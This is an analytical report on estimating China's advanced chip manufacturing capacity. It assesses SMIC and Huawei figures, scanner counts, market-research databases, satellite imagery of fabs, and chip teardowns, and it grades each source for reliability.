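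The gap between 45,000 and 20,000 could come from tools that had been bought but weren't yet part of a completed production line. An estimate based on equipment purchases could include those tools, while a count of current output would not. In February 2026, SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the company had bought key equipment early but might not yet have the supporting equipment, so some of its new tools might not add capacity that year (The Manila Times, *SMIC to add wafer capacity to meet strong chip demand*, 2026). Zhao didn't say which processes the tools were for, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

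Ordinary idle capacity is a less likely explanation, because SMIC used 95.7% of its total capacity in the fourth quarter of 2025. Channel Insider reports that SMIC's utilisation generally peaks at around 95%, because the company reserves some capacity for research and product qualification. But the 95.7% figure covers the whole company, and utilisation could be lower on its advanced lines.

SMIC's results for 2026 don't settle the question. The company planned to add capacity for about 40,000 more 300 mm wafers a month, across all processes, and had added around 16,000 by the end of June. AnySilicon (2026) gives SMIC's total capacity as 1.097 million wafers a month in "8-inch equivalents", a unit based on older, smaller wafers. Dividing by 2.25, the ratio of the areas, gives about 490,000 wafers at 300 mm. Patel and colleagues' forecast requires 15,000 of the year's 40,000 new wafers to be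 advanced, which is possible. Nikkei's goal of 100,000 is much harder, because it would take about two years of SMIC's entire expansion.

Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, may also contribute a little. It expects to make several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* (2026).

The dispute matters less for AI chips because even Nikkei's lower figure could be enough for the 1.5 million accelerators that Epoch projects for Huawei in 2026, depending on how many wafers SMIC uses for phone processors. If all of those accelerators were 910Cs, with a 35% die yield and a 75% packaging yield, they would use about 12,000 wafers a month. The smaller dies of the Ascend 950 would reduce that number. The higher estimate would matter more if Huawei obtained enough memory for several million accelerators.

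### Huawei's $7.3 billion

In 2024, Patel and colleagues estimated that companies they attributed to Huawei would spend $7.3 billion that year on foreign wafer fab equipment, 27% more than in 2023. This would make Huawei's network the fourth-largest buyer in the world. The US government had not put some of these companies on its restricted list.

SMIC's accounts give a rough rate for converting that spending into wafer capacity. SMIC spent $8.1 billion in 2025 and added capacity for 50,000 wafers (300 mm) a month, or $162,000 for each additional wafer per month. At that rate, $7.3 billion would buy capacity for about 45,000 wafers a month.

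The real figure for advanced logic is probably much lower. Much of SMIC's expansion is for older processes, which need fewer passes through each machine, while Huawei's network also buys tools for memory, packaging and optics. On the other hand, SMIC's spending includes more than foreign equipment, which makes its cost per wafer look too high. The total is also uncertain. Growth of 27% implies that spending was about $5.7 billion in 2023, or $13 billion over two years, but Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 only that Huawei had bought more than $9 billion of tools.

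Production has been slow to follow. The 2025 article cited reports suggesting that Huawei's own fabs could together outproduce SMIC in 2026. But Tom's Hardware reported that two Huawei-linked companies, PengXinWei and Dongguan Guangmao Technologies, were still building pilot lines and development capacity in early 2026.

### Tools that add less capacity than expected

Stockpiling is probably the largest source of error in estimating when shipped equipment will add capacity. American controls often take effect months before Dutch and Japanese ones, and Patel and colleagues describe Chinese companies rushing to order years' worth of equipment in between. CXMT stockpiled tools in 2024 because it expected the United States to restrict it. Shipments may therefore jump because buyers expect new controls, even if they aren't about to make more chips.

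Most immersion scanners in China are also never used to make AI chips. ASML's chief financial officer expects China to provide around 20% of the company's 2026 system revenue, driven by demand for mainstream logic and memory chips, according to *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (Asianet Newsable, 2026). ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion scanners worldwide this year. If 20% of them, or 26, went to China, they could make 65,000 to 98,000 7 nm wafers a month, at 2,500 to 3,750 per scanner. That is at least four times the growth Patel and colleagues expect from SMIC in 2026.

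A buyer's stated purpose isn't enough to infer which chips a scanner will make. ASML is still allowed to sell some immersion models to China, including the NXT:1980Di, which heise online's *Lithography systems* (2025) pictures among the permitted machines. Patel and colleagues say that scanners in the NXT:1980 series can make 7 nm-class chips. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, they describe how a company that isn't on the restricted list can import tools for older processes and pass them to a neighbour, sometimes along an overhead track that connects two fabs. Companies can also take delivery at a warehouse and move the tools later.

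### Capacity that shipment records miss

Shipment data can also understate capacity by missing resold or rerouted machines. ASML says that about 95% of the systems it has sold in the last 30 years are still in use, and owners can resell them. ASML (2026) lists 27 of the 327 systems it sold in 2025 as used, but that figure excludes machines that owners sold without ASML's involvement. According to Patel and colleagues, buyers can also get restricted machines through a third country because Japan and the Netherlands lack re-export controls that match the American ones.

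Upgrades add capacity without adding machines, so unit sales do not reflect them. In 2025, ASML sped up many EUV scanners already in customers' fabs and recorded the income as service and upgrade revenue. Making TSMC's roughly 200 EUV scanners 10% faster would be equivalent to adding 20 more, which is over 40% of the number ASML sold worldwide that year.

Chinese-made tools don't appear in any foreign export data. TrendForce (2026) reports that SMIC has been testing a domestic immersion scanner since September 2025, and Tom's Hardware cites a report of five such machines in 2026. If those five matched ASML's, they could make 12,500 to 19,000 7 nm wafers a month, about equal to the growth Patel and colleagues expect from SMIC this year. They almost certainly won't match ASML's soon. Nobody has published their speed or accuracy, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives 2035 as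 its median date for a commercially viable Chinese scanner capable of 7 nm.

A scanner also needs a matching "track", a machine that coats the wafer with light-sensitive film and develops the pattern after exposure. The Japanese company Tokyo Electron had 89% of the track market in 2022. Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the film for immersion lithography, so a count of domestic scanners would still overstate how much those companies could produce without imports.

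### Spare parts and servicing

The formula assumes that scanners keep working, but Chinese fabs depend on foreign companies for much of their maintenance. ASML can service most of its machines in China, but its former chief executive has said it cannot use export-controlled American spare parts. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would ban the sale and servicing of immersion scanners throughout China.

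If poor maintenance reduced effective uptime from 90% to 60%, a fab would lose a third of its capacity with no change in the number of scanners. A full ban could have a larger effect. In 2024, Patel and colleagues argued that if the United States blocked all equipment with any American content, existing Chinese fabs would be severely handicapped, if not inoperable, within six months. They support tighter controls, and Chinese companies have had time to stockpile parts since then, so their forecast may overstate the damage.

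### An upper limit for future years

Scanner counts are more useful for setting an upper limit on future capacity than for measuring current output. A fab can't expose more wafers than its scanners allow, and new scanners take years to order, build and install. Some of ASML's customers are already interested in placing orders for 2030. ASML plans to raise its capacity for immersion scanners by 30% in 2027, to about 170 a year, so an estimator can already set a rough upper limit on how many will enter use by 2028.

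A shortage of immersion scanners is unlikely to keep China from its target of 100,000 advanced wafers a month, but it could limit a larger expansion. The target would take 13 to 40 scanners, and China has probably bought more than that already. Nikkei also reports a goal of adding 500,000 wafers a month by 2030, which would take another 63 to 200. At 3,750 wafers a month per scanner, China would need 133 more, slightly more than ASML expects to ship worldwide in 2026. China could get that many by 2030 if it kept buying at recent rates or moved scanners from older processes, but probably not if the MATCH Act passed soon and domestic scanners remained poor.

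The limit is too loose to help much with estimates for the current year. SMIC could have enough scanners for 100,000 advanced wafers a month and still make fewer than 20,000 if it lacked another necessary machine or used the scanners for 28 nm chips. Even on a complete line, wafers spend months in production, so a scanner first used in the second half of a year may add nothing to that year's output.

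## How reliable market-research capacity databases are

Scanner counts give only a loose upper limit on capacity, so most estimators take current figures from a market-research firm, or from a news story that quotes one. Some of these firms sell lists of fabs with each one's monthly wafer capacity. Some entries come from companies' own reports, some from interviews with suppliers, and some from a model that fills the gaps, but they all look equally precise.

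### Who compiles the figures

The trade body SEMI publishes one of the longest lists, the *World Fab Forecast* (2026). Its third-quarter edition covers 1,612 fabs and production lines, and a single copy costs non-members $5,600. SEMI says its analysts speak to company executives, visit sites, and read financial statements and press releases, then add "best-educated estimates" from a forecast model. An outsider can't tell how many entries depend on the model.

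SEMI also runs surveys in which companies submit their sales every month or quarter and receive the combined results. Survey answers are closer to a measurement because each company reports its own sales, but the published totals don't show which fab bought a tool.

Knometa Research's *Global Wafer Capacity* covers more than 400 fabs. Trevor Yancey created it at the research firm IC Insights in 2007 and took over the business in December 2021. Knometa adds up capacity fab by fab and also works down from chip demand. Its list is shorter than SEMI's partly because it covers only integrated circuits, while SEMI also counts lines that make discrete components, such as single power transistors.

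Counterpoint, IDC and Omdia mostly sell estimates of shipments, revenue and market share, which an estimator has to convert into wafers. TrendForce estimates how much of their capacity foundries are using, and SemiAnalysis models individual companies and their fabs. All five sell their detailed data, so outsiders often see only a headline figure with little explanation of how the firm got it.

TrendForce also has a news service that works independently of its researchers and summarises other outlets. Its article on SMIC's third-quarter 2025 results, for example, relies on the Wall Street Journal and the Chinese site Ijiwei. An estimator who cited that article as TrendForce's research would give it too much weight.

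More detail doesn't necessarily mean better evidence. Semico Research, a market-research firm, advertises forecasts that are often "several levels more granular" than the sales data that chip companies pool. The extra detail isn't in the pooled data, so it must come from Semico's contacts and models.

### The end of the pooled statistics

Until 2011, chipmakers also pooled their capacity figures in a quarterly survey called SICAS. According to EE Times' *SIA pulls plug on fab capacity report* (2012), the survey covered 88% of world capacity when it began in the 1990s and 70% by the time TSMC left in 2011. TSMC considered its capacity for each process a trade secret. UMC then left because it would have been the only Taiwanese foundry in the survey, "a data pool of one" according to its spokesman. Coverage fell to 57%, and the US Semiconductor Industry Association discontinued the survey after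 the fourth quarter of 2011.

Pooling data hides each company's figures only while several similar companies contribute, so a pool can end when one large company leaves. Any new survey of advanced fabs would face the same problem, since TSMC has about 90% of the relevant capacity.

Jewell (2014), in *Semiconductor Capacity Utilization Rising*, tried to fill the gap with other sources. Jewell divided the wafers that TSMC and UMC shipped by their stated capacity and got a utilisation rate above 100% for two quarters of 2014. Federal Reserve data gave about 70% for fabs in the United States. Jewell assumed the world average lay in between and settled on "over 80%", but a 30-point range is too wide to show whether the industry had spare capacity.

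China has lost a public series too. TrendForce (2024) lists the Chinese semiconductor association's quarterly figures for chip-manufacturing sales as discontinued.

### What SMIC still publishes

SMIC used to report how much of its revenue came from each process. According to DIGITIMES, SMIC stopped giving the share from FinFET processes (14 nm and below) in the second quarter of 2020 and dropped the whole breakdown in the first quarter of 2022. It still publishes its total capacity, shipments and utilisation, and it divides sales by region, wafer size and product type, but AI chips are not one of the product categories.

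An estimator could easily misuse these totals. 聯合新聞網's *中芯好猛Q3獲利增1.2倍 三項業務爆發推升* reports that SMIC had capacity for 1.116 million wafers a month in the third quarter of 2026, with a utilisation rate of 97.3%. But SMIC's *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026) measures capacity in 8-inch equivalents, counting each 300 mm wafer as 2.25, so the capacity is equivalent to about 496,000 300 mm wafers a month across all processes.

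Multiplying capacity by utilisation also overstates wafer shipments. SMIC shipped 3.033 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers in the quarter, 91% of what its quarter-end capacity would allow over three months. Multiplying that capacity by the 97.3% utilisation rate would overstate shipments by about 7%. Some of the extra wafers may have shipped later or gone to research, and some of the capacity was new.

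### Common mistakes with capacity figures

Totals for existing capacity often include planned capacity. SEMI's current list includes 150 lines, 9% of the total, that it expects to start volume production in 2026 or later "with varying probabilities". Entries also change quickly. *New Fab Facilities*, an older SEMI press release, describes changes to 222 lines, about a fifth of the list, since the August 2016 edition, which covered just over 1,100.

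Mixing wafer sizes can make compatible figures look contradictory. SEMI forecast world capacity of 30 million wafers a month for 2024, while TechInsights' *300mm Fab Capacity to Surpass 10M Wafers per Month in 2025* (2025) gives a third of that for 2025, but covers only 300 mm wafers. If SEMI's total is in 8-inch equivalents, a common unit for such totals, then 10 million 300 mm wafers account for 22.5 million of it, and smaller wafers could account for the rest.

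Utilisation rates have the same problem. Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026) compares TrendForce's 88% average for 8-inch lines at the top ten foundries with SMIC's rate of nearly 94%. But SMIC's rate covers all its lines, and 12-inch wafers bring in more than three-quarters of its wafer revenue.

Process categories are often too broad for estimating AI chip supply. Knometa sorts capacity into four generations, from "leading edge" to "large feature", and a bank's figure for "advanced" Chinese capacity can include everything from 28 nm down, even though a 28 nm line can't make an Ascend chip.

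Some reports also mistake capacity additions for total capacity, as Tom's Hardware did with UBS's 2025 figure for advanced Chinese fabs. DonanımHaber's *Çin, iki yıl içerisinde gelişmiş çip üretimini 5 kat arttırabilir* does the same with UBS's 2026 figure of 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, then gives a total of 150,000 to 160,000 by the end of 2027. If the 2026 figure were a total, China would have to add at least 90,000 wafers a month in 2027 alone. The increase needed in 2027 is smaller if the 2025 and 2026 figures are additions, since together they already come to 80,000 to 110,000.

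### Estimates that rely on each other

A single estimate can look well supported when several articles repeat it. Reuters, Tom's Hardware and DonanımHaber all give China's output of 7 nm and 5 nm-class chips as fewer than 20,000 wafers a month, but all three took the figure from Nikkei.

Details can also change as a figure passes from one outlet to another. Tom's Hardware wrote that SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to reach roughly 50,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025. DonanımHaber, which links to that article, gave the year as 2026. A reader who found both might think that SemiAnalysis had delayed its forecast by a year.

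Circular sourcing is harder to spot inside a model. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* takes its figures for TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity from SemiWiki, TrendForce and DIGITIMES. Epoch's guide to the same data lists SemiWiki and TrendForce among the "independent" estimates that its results agree with. Agreement with them on CoWoS capacity would not confirm the figures, because the figures came partly from them, but they could still provide a check on other quantities. JP Morgan, which the guide also lists, is a better check because it isn't among the listed sources of the capacity figures.

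SEMI's own products also depend on each other. SEMI compares its fab forecast with its equipment survey, then uses the fab forecast to guide part of its equipment sales forecast. If the two forecasts agree, that is partly because SEMI used one to make the other.

The people who supply a capacity figure may benefit from it. Toolmakers want investors to expect more fabs, foundries want customers to think capacity is scarce, and governments announce ambitious targets. SemiAnalysis has argued for tighter export controls, and a high estimate of SMIC's capacity supports that case. Their figures may still be right, but these incentives are a reason to look for evidence from sources with different interests.

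### Three forecasts compared with later figures

In 2024, DIGITIMES reported a forecast of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, citing people in the equipment industry. TweakTown's *TSMC to expand CoWoS equipment orders* repeats the figures. The table compares them with Epoch's later ranges.

| Date | Forecast, wafers a month | Later range, wafers a month | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 36,000 | 35,000–40,000 | Within the range |
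| 2025 | 50,000 | 65,000–75,000 at year-end | 23–33% too low |
| 2026 | At least 55,000 | 90,000–110,000 at year-end (still a forecast) | Up to 50% too low |

The forecast was good for a few months ahead and poor after that. It put the capacity TSMC would add in 2025 at 14,000 wafers a month, less than half of the 32,500 that Epoch's midpoints imply. One likely reason is that equipment suppliers know about the orders they already have, but not the ones TSMC will place next year.

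The score for 2025 depends on whether "50,000 in 2025" meant the average for the year or the figure at the end of it. If it was an average, it was only 7% below the average that Epoch's method gives. But the 2024 figure was explicitly for the end of the year, so the 2025 figure probably was too.

The later figures are also analysts' estimates. Epoch's chip counts, which are based mainly on company revenue, provide a partial check. They imply that the four largest US designers used about 56,000 CoWoS wafers a month in the last quarter of 2025. If that's roughly right, TSMC's capacity must have been above 50,000 wafers a month.

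SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would have capacity for 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. This forecast is harder to judge because Nikkei's much lower figure is for output rather than capacity, and the forecast may include unfinished production lines.

SMIC's results for the third quarter of 2026 make idle capacity an even less likely explanation for the gap. Utilisation was 97.3%, so only about 13,000 wafers a month of its 496,000 capacity went unused. If 45,000 of that capacity was advanced, SMIC would have made at least 32,000 advanced wafers a month, even if all the unused capacity was on advanced lines. So if advanced output was still below 20,000, either the forecast was too high or it included tools that SMIC didn't yet count as capacity. This assumes that no other line ran above 100%, which isn't certain, since Hua Hong reported nearly 103% utilisation in the second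 quarter.

In July, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) still described that capacity as a more immediate limit than chip design. But a shortage doesn't show how much capacity there is, because demand could exceed either figure.

Knometa's forecast for China did better. According to Evertiq's *China to become the largest source of IC wafer capacity by 2026*, Knometa expected China to rise from 19% of the world's capacity at the end of 2023 to first place in 2026. SEMI now expects China to "maintain" the largest capacity in 2026 and 2027, which suggests China took the lead slightly earlier than Knometa predicted. The comparison is imperfect because SEMI counts more types of chip than Knometa does.

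The result is little help in estimating Chinese AI chip production, though, because Knometa's figure covers all fabs in China, including foreign-owned ones. Chinese companies owned only 11% of world capacity at the end of 2023.

### Grading a figure before using it

An estimator can grade a capacity figure in five steps:

1. Find the original source, and count every article that repeats it as one source.
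2. Write down the company, process, wafer size and date. Note whether the figure is planned capacity, installed capacity or output, and whether it is a year-end rate or an average.
3. Work out how the source could know. A company can count its own wafers, while a supplier knows its own orders and an analyst may have only a model.
4. Ask who would benefit if the figure were too high or too low.
5. Test it against a different kind of evidence, such as revenue, scanner counts or shipments of finished chips.

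A company's own figure gets a grade of A if it is clearly defined, and an outside estimate gets a B if a different kind of evidence supports it. Figures that depend on one unpublished model or on unnamed sources get a C. Targets and figures with no clear date, unit or process get a D.

| Figure | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC's total capacity, 1.116 million 8-inch equivalents a month | A | SMIC reports it and defines the unit, but it doesn't separate advanced wafers |
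| TSMC's CoWoS capacity, 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 | B | Chip counts based on revenue support a figure of about this size |
| SMIC's advanced capacity, 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 | C | It comes from one firm's model |
| China's advanced output, under 20,000 wafers a month in February 2026 | C | It comes from Nikkei's unnamed sources |
| China's advanced output, 100,000 wafers a month within one to two years | D | It is a target |

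Each grade applies to a particular use. SMIC's total gets an A as a measure of the whole company, but it would be a poor basis for estimating Ascend production. When two C figures conflict, an estimator should run the calculation with each instead of averaging them, because neither source supports the average. A D figure is useful only as a scenario. Forecasts more than a year ahead need a wide range even when the source is good, since TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.3 to 1.5 times the forecast made in 2024.

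## Satellite images and public records of fabs

Outsiders can use satellite images to check part of a fab's capacity figure. The images are good evidence of the fab's size and when it was built, but much weaker evidence of how many wafers it processes. They show almost nothing about which chips are on those wafers.

### What images show

In an optical satellite image, a fab is a large, windowless building surrounded by cooling towers, chemical tanks, an electrical substation, and a plant that separates nitrogen from air. The roof hides the cleanroom, where machines process the wafers, so an analyst has to guess the cleanroom's size from the size of the building.

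Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites take free images in which each pixel covers 10 metres, so a fab 300 metres long is 30 pixels long. That is enough to follow construction but not to pick out a cooling tower. Commercial satellites can resolve details smaller than a metre (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, 2024).

Thermal images measure surface temperature, which can show that a fab's cooling system is running. Heat is only a rough guide to production. A cleanroom's fans and air conditioning run all day even when few wafers are moving through it, so a half-used fab can look almost as warm as a full one. Radar works at night and through cloud, so it can fill gaps in a construction record during a rainy season.

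Satellite images of a fab don't show its process, product or yield. A 28 nm line and a 7 nm line can occupy identical buildings and use some of the same scanners.

### From floor area to wafers

The conversion from a building to a capacity is:

wafers per month = footprint × cleanroom share × cleanroom floors × wafers per m² of cleanroom

The last input comes from fabs whose capacity and cleanroom area the analyst already knows. It depends heavily on the process, because a wafer that goes through more steps needs more machines and therefore more floor space.

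Samsung's P2 fab in Pyeongtaek, South Korea, makes memory chips and has a gross area of 128,999 m², according to Blackridge Research's *Top 10 Largest Semiconductor Fabs in the World 2026*. The other inputs below are assumptions for illustration.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanroom share of footprint | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| Wafers a month per m² of cleanroom | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
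| Cleanroom floors | 1 | – | 2 |

The middle values give about 65,000 wafers a month with one cleanroom floor and 129,000 with two. The estimate ranges from 23,000 with all the low values to 335,000 with all the high ones. If the first two ranges are independent 90% intervals and one floor is as likely as two, the combined 90% interval is about 34,000 to 220,000. "Gross area" may also already include the floor area of every storey, in which case multiplying by two floors counts the same space twice.

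An estimate with a sixfold range isn't much use alone. The analyst can narrow it a lot by comparing the building with a similar fab from the same company whose capacity is known. If the new building has the same layout and 1.5 times the footprint, its full capacity should be about 1.5 times as high, and the analyst doesn't need to guess the cleanroom share. Both methods estimate capacity when the building is full of tools, which the owner may not have bought yet.

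The next step is to date the stages of construction. Cleanrooms typically take around two years to build, according to TweakTown, though CXMT reportedly builds them faster. The stages can also overlap. Blackridge Research reports that Samsung used temporary permits to start installing the cleanroom at its P4 fab before the building was complete, which brought full production forward by six months. An analyst who assumed that installation began only when the building looked finished would have estimated too late a date for P4's output.

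Satellite images are a good check on what companies say about construction. CFi.CN's *卫星遥感确认半导体资本开支加速 洁净室板块迎建设高峰* (2026) describes a research note that used China's Jilin-1 satellites to follow new fabs in several countries. Progress at Micron's sites broadly matched the company's disclosures. For data centres, however, the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found inconsistencies between companies' announcements and the activity visible on the ground.

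### Checking against public records

Records can supply some of what the roof hides, but each kind has its own problems.

| Record | What it can add | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Building permits | Number of storeys, floor plans, start dates | The owner may change the plan or never build |
| Tenders | Gas, water and cleanroom systems, sometimes machines | Private companies may not publish them, and an award is not a delivery |
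| Environmental filings | Planned output, chemicals, waste water | They often describe the largest plan, years before production |
| Power and water use | Whether the site is running, and roughly how hard | One connection may serve several buildings, and substations have spare capacity |
| Job advertisements | Processes and tools that staff will work on | The jobs may be in research or at another site |

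Environmental filings are probably the best place to start, because a regulator can't judge a factory's emissions without knowing roughly what it will make and how much. Power use is the best check on whether a finished building is operating. The planned output in a filing and the capacity estimated from floor area are both upper limits, so agreement between them confirms the size of the project but not its current production.

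### The bridge between two SMIC fabs

In 2024, Patel and colleagues described an overhead track that crosses a bridge between two of SMIC's fabs, which would make the buildings effectively one fab. The US government had restricted exports to one because it works on advanced chips, while the other officially runs only older processes.

An image can show that an enclosed bridge exists, but not whether it carries wafers, staff, pipes or all three. The claim that SMIC uses the bridge to share restricted technology is an inference from the bridge's position and SMIC's incentives. Patel and colleagues support the claim by asking whether readers believe that SMIC shares nothing, which expresses a reasonable suspicion but provides no evidence.

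The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement* (2024) identifies the restricted fab as SMIC South. The committee complained that officials could block a company from shipping a tool there, then approve the same tool for the building at the other end of the bridge. A letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) also describes the bridge, but it cites Patel and colleagues, so it isn't an independent source.

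The US changed its export rules in December 2024. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024), officials would now refuse all controlled exports to SMIC by default, but would review items used to make older 200 mm wafers case by case. Under new guidance in the Federal Register (2024), exporters should treat two buildings as a single facility if a bridge or tunnel connects them and one makes advanced chips. This doesn't apply if the Commerce Department has issued an opinion that the facility's process isn't advanced.

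The Select Committee called the treatment of connected fabs a new loophole. That criticism doesn't seem to fit the default rule, which puts both buildings under the controls, but the exception could be a loophole if officials granted opinions too easily.

The bridge makes it unclear which floor area an estimator should count. If the two fabs are the same size, leaving out the second could halve the estimate of advanced capacity. Including it assumes that SMIC uses the whole building for advanced chips, which nobody outside the company has shown.

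### The Huawei-linked plants in Shenzhen

In May 2025, the Financial Times compared satellite images from 2022 and April 2025 and reported that Huawei was building three chip plants in Guanlan, an area of Shenzhen. heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* credits the images to Planet Labs, a satellite company, and says the newspaper also relied on site visits and sources close to the manufacturers. According to TrendForce's summary, the plants had gone up quickly since 2022 and had a distinctive design.

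The images show that three large plants went up in about three years, but they don't establish that Huawei controls them. Asia Business Daily's *Building an 'AI Supply Chain' in Shenzhen with Equipment, Design, and Production* reports that two of the three formally belong to other companies, the chipmaking-tool maker SiCarrier and the memory maker SwaySure. A common design would fit with Huawei being behind all three plants, but also with separate companies hiring the same architect. The case for Huawei's control therefore rests mainly on the Financial Times's human sources and on the companies' known ties to Huawei. All three summaries repeat the Financial Times, so they count as one source.

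Patel and colleagues used images in a similar way in 2024. One shows Pengjin, a gallium nitride start-up that was allowed to import most tools, building a cleanroom across the street from PengXinWei, which was on the restricted list. Another shows a new fab, owned by Pensun, next to SMIC. The images show that the buildings are close together, and corporate records may show who owns them, but neither shows whether the companies moved tools between them.

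A fab that appears in a satellite image may not be making chips yet. Patel and colleagues described PengXinWei as a producer of advanced logic in October 2024, but it was still at the pilot-line stage in early 2026.

### CXMT's site in Hefei

CXMT is a better test of how useful satellite images are because it has since published detailed accounts. The site is easy to find. A user called gelgoog labeled Fab 1, Fab 2A and Fab 2B on a low-resolution Sentinel-2 image from August 2024 in the hobbyist forum thread *Chinese semiconductor thread II*. But the labels depend on already knowing the site's layout, since nothing in such an image distinguishes a memory fab from any other.

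A fab's surroundings help to identify it. *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) describes a gas plant on the site of a CXMT fab and two packaging and testing companies separated from the fab by only a street or a wall. One of them, Xinfeng, gets more than 99% of its revenue from CXMT. An analyst could see the neighbouring building in a satellite image but would need financial records to learn which company it serves.

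Counting fab buildings gives a fairly good estimate of capacity. CXMT, for example, has three fabs, two near Hefei and one in Beijing, according to Tom's Hardware. An unofficial figure of 100,000 wafers a month per fab gives a total of 300,000, which is also what Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to reach by the end of 2025. Wang and colleagues later estimated about 265,000 for that date, so the forecast was about 13% too high.

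The buildings are a worse guide to changes in capacity. Wang and colleagues expect capacity to reach about 350,000 by the end of 2026, before CXMT's Shanghai site starts up. Most of the extra 85,000 must therefore come from Hefei and Beijing, and some of it will probably come from new tools installed in existing buildings.

Satellite images can't show a fab's product mix. In 2025, Patel and colleagues captioned a picture of CXMT's Hefei site as a facility for "DRAM and HBM production". Wang and colleagues estimate that HBM used about 5,000 of CXMT's 265,000 wafers a month at the end of that year, or 2%. They based this partly on the filings for CXMT's stock-market listing, which indicate that ordinary memory brought in roughly 99% of its revenue. Anyone who assigned a tenth of the site's capacity to HBM would have overestimated HBM's share fivefold.

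### Could satellites find an undeclared fab?

All of these analysts knew where to look, but finding a fab that a government wants to hide is harder. The literature on AI treaties makes stronger claims about this than its evidence supports. Wasil and colleagues list semiconductor manufacturing among the things that remote sensing can detect from visual and thermal signatures, but their details are about data centres, such as specialised cooling units and the heat from processors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes fabs among the construction projects that satellites may detect, and rates the method as highly feasible within a year. It also warns that data centres may be hard to tell from other industrial buildings in satellite images.

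That objection applies to fabs too. A gas plant and exhaust equipment rule out an ordinary warehouse, but factories for display panels and solar cells also have large cleanrooms. Hefei itself is a centre for BOE, the world's largest maker of display panels. Even when a building is known to be a data centre, analysts often need documents to tell what it is used for. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, but relies on Huawei's documents to infer that much of it is for AI.

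Because secret fabs are rare, even accurate analysts can flag far more ordinary buildings than fabs. Suppose a country has 1,000 large industrial buildings and one of them is a secret fab. If analysts correctly flag 95% of fabs and wrongly flag 5% of everything else, they will have about 51 suspects, at most one of which is the fab. That list is still useful if inspectors can visit all 51 sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes a similar process for hidden AI data centres, in which analysts use images and open sources to pick out suspect sites for inspection. Without inspections, analysts would need other evidence, such as tool shipments or a whistleblower, to identify the fab.

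A secret fab might not be very large, either. With the illustrative ratios used for P2, the 12,000 wafers a month that could supply 1.5 million Ascend 910Cs a year would need 6,000 to 24,000 m² of cleanroom. If the cleanroom filled half of a single-storey building, the footprint would be 12,000 to 48,000 m², between a tenth and two-fifths of P2's. (Whether a secret fab could get the tools and materials to make useful chips is a separate question.)

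Nuclear monitoring is the usual precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to check what states report and to plan inspections, as Wasil and colleagues note. Analysts have also identified sites without a state's help. Hindustan Times' *Satellite images from China show expansion of secret nuclear weapons facilities* describes a double-fenced complex in Sichuan with a 360-foot ventilation stack, where experts believe China makes the plutonium cores of warheads. Its layout resembles that of such plants in other countries, which is strong evidence because these plants are extremely rare. Fabs are much more common. SEMI lists more than 1,600 fabs and chip production lines, most of them irrelevant to AI, so a building that resembles a fab is far more likely to be one of those than a fab that makes AI chips.

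A fab takes years to build, which gives analysts time to spot the construction in satellite images. If they only suspect a site later, they can check archived images. A government could try to hide a fab by building it underground or by pumping its waste heat into a lake or river, two methods that Wasil and colleagues suggest for hiding data centres. Geophysical surveys can detect some underground construction, but they add cost and produce more false alarms.

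Hiding production inside a declared fab would probably be easier than hiding a whole building. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers undeclared machines at a declared site and suggests inspecting the site, monitoring everything that passes through the perimeter, and comparing the building with its declared design to find secret rooms. All of these checks require access on the ground.

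## Teardowns that trace a chip to its fab

In a teardown, a laboratory takes apart a finished chip and works out who made each piece of silicon inside. Teardowns are useful because satellite images can't show which chips a fab makes. TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, did the best-known teardowns of Huawei's chips. In 2023 it found that SMIC had made a 7 nm-class phone processor. In 2024 it found a TSMC die in one of Huawei's AI accelerators, four years after TSMC says it stopped supplying Huawei.

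### Opening the package

The lab first reads the text printed on the package. The original Ascend 910, for example, is marked Hi1980-RTCV100, according to TechInsights' *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis*. This text identifies the product but usually not the foundry.

Some packages also carry a date code. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports a teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor and finds that CXMT packaged one phone's memory in week 45 of 2025. The code gives only the latest date the die could have been made, because a die can sit in stock for years before it is packaged.

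X-rays come next because they leave the chip intact. Computed tomography combines X-ray images from many angles to show how many dies are in the package and how large they are. Ahmad and Wagner used it to estimate the size of the CXMT memory dies. Their estimate was consistent with the known density of one of CXMT's processes, which supports the marking on the package.

Technicians then remove the lid and photograph the dies, some of which carry their maker's name or part number. The Samsung memory in another Kirin 9030 has the letters SEC on the silicon, and Ahmad and Wagner identified the exact part.

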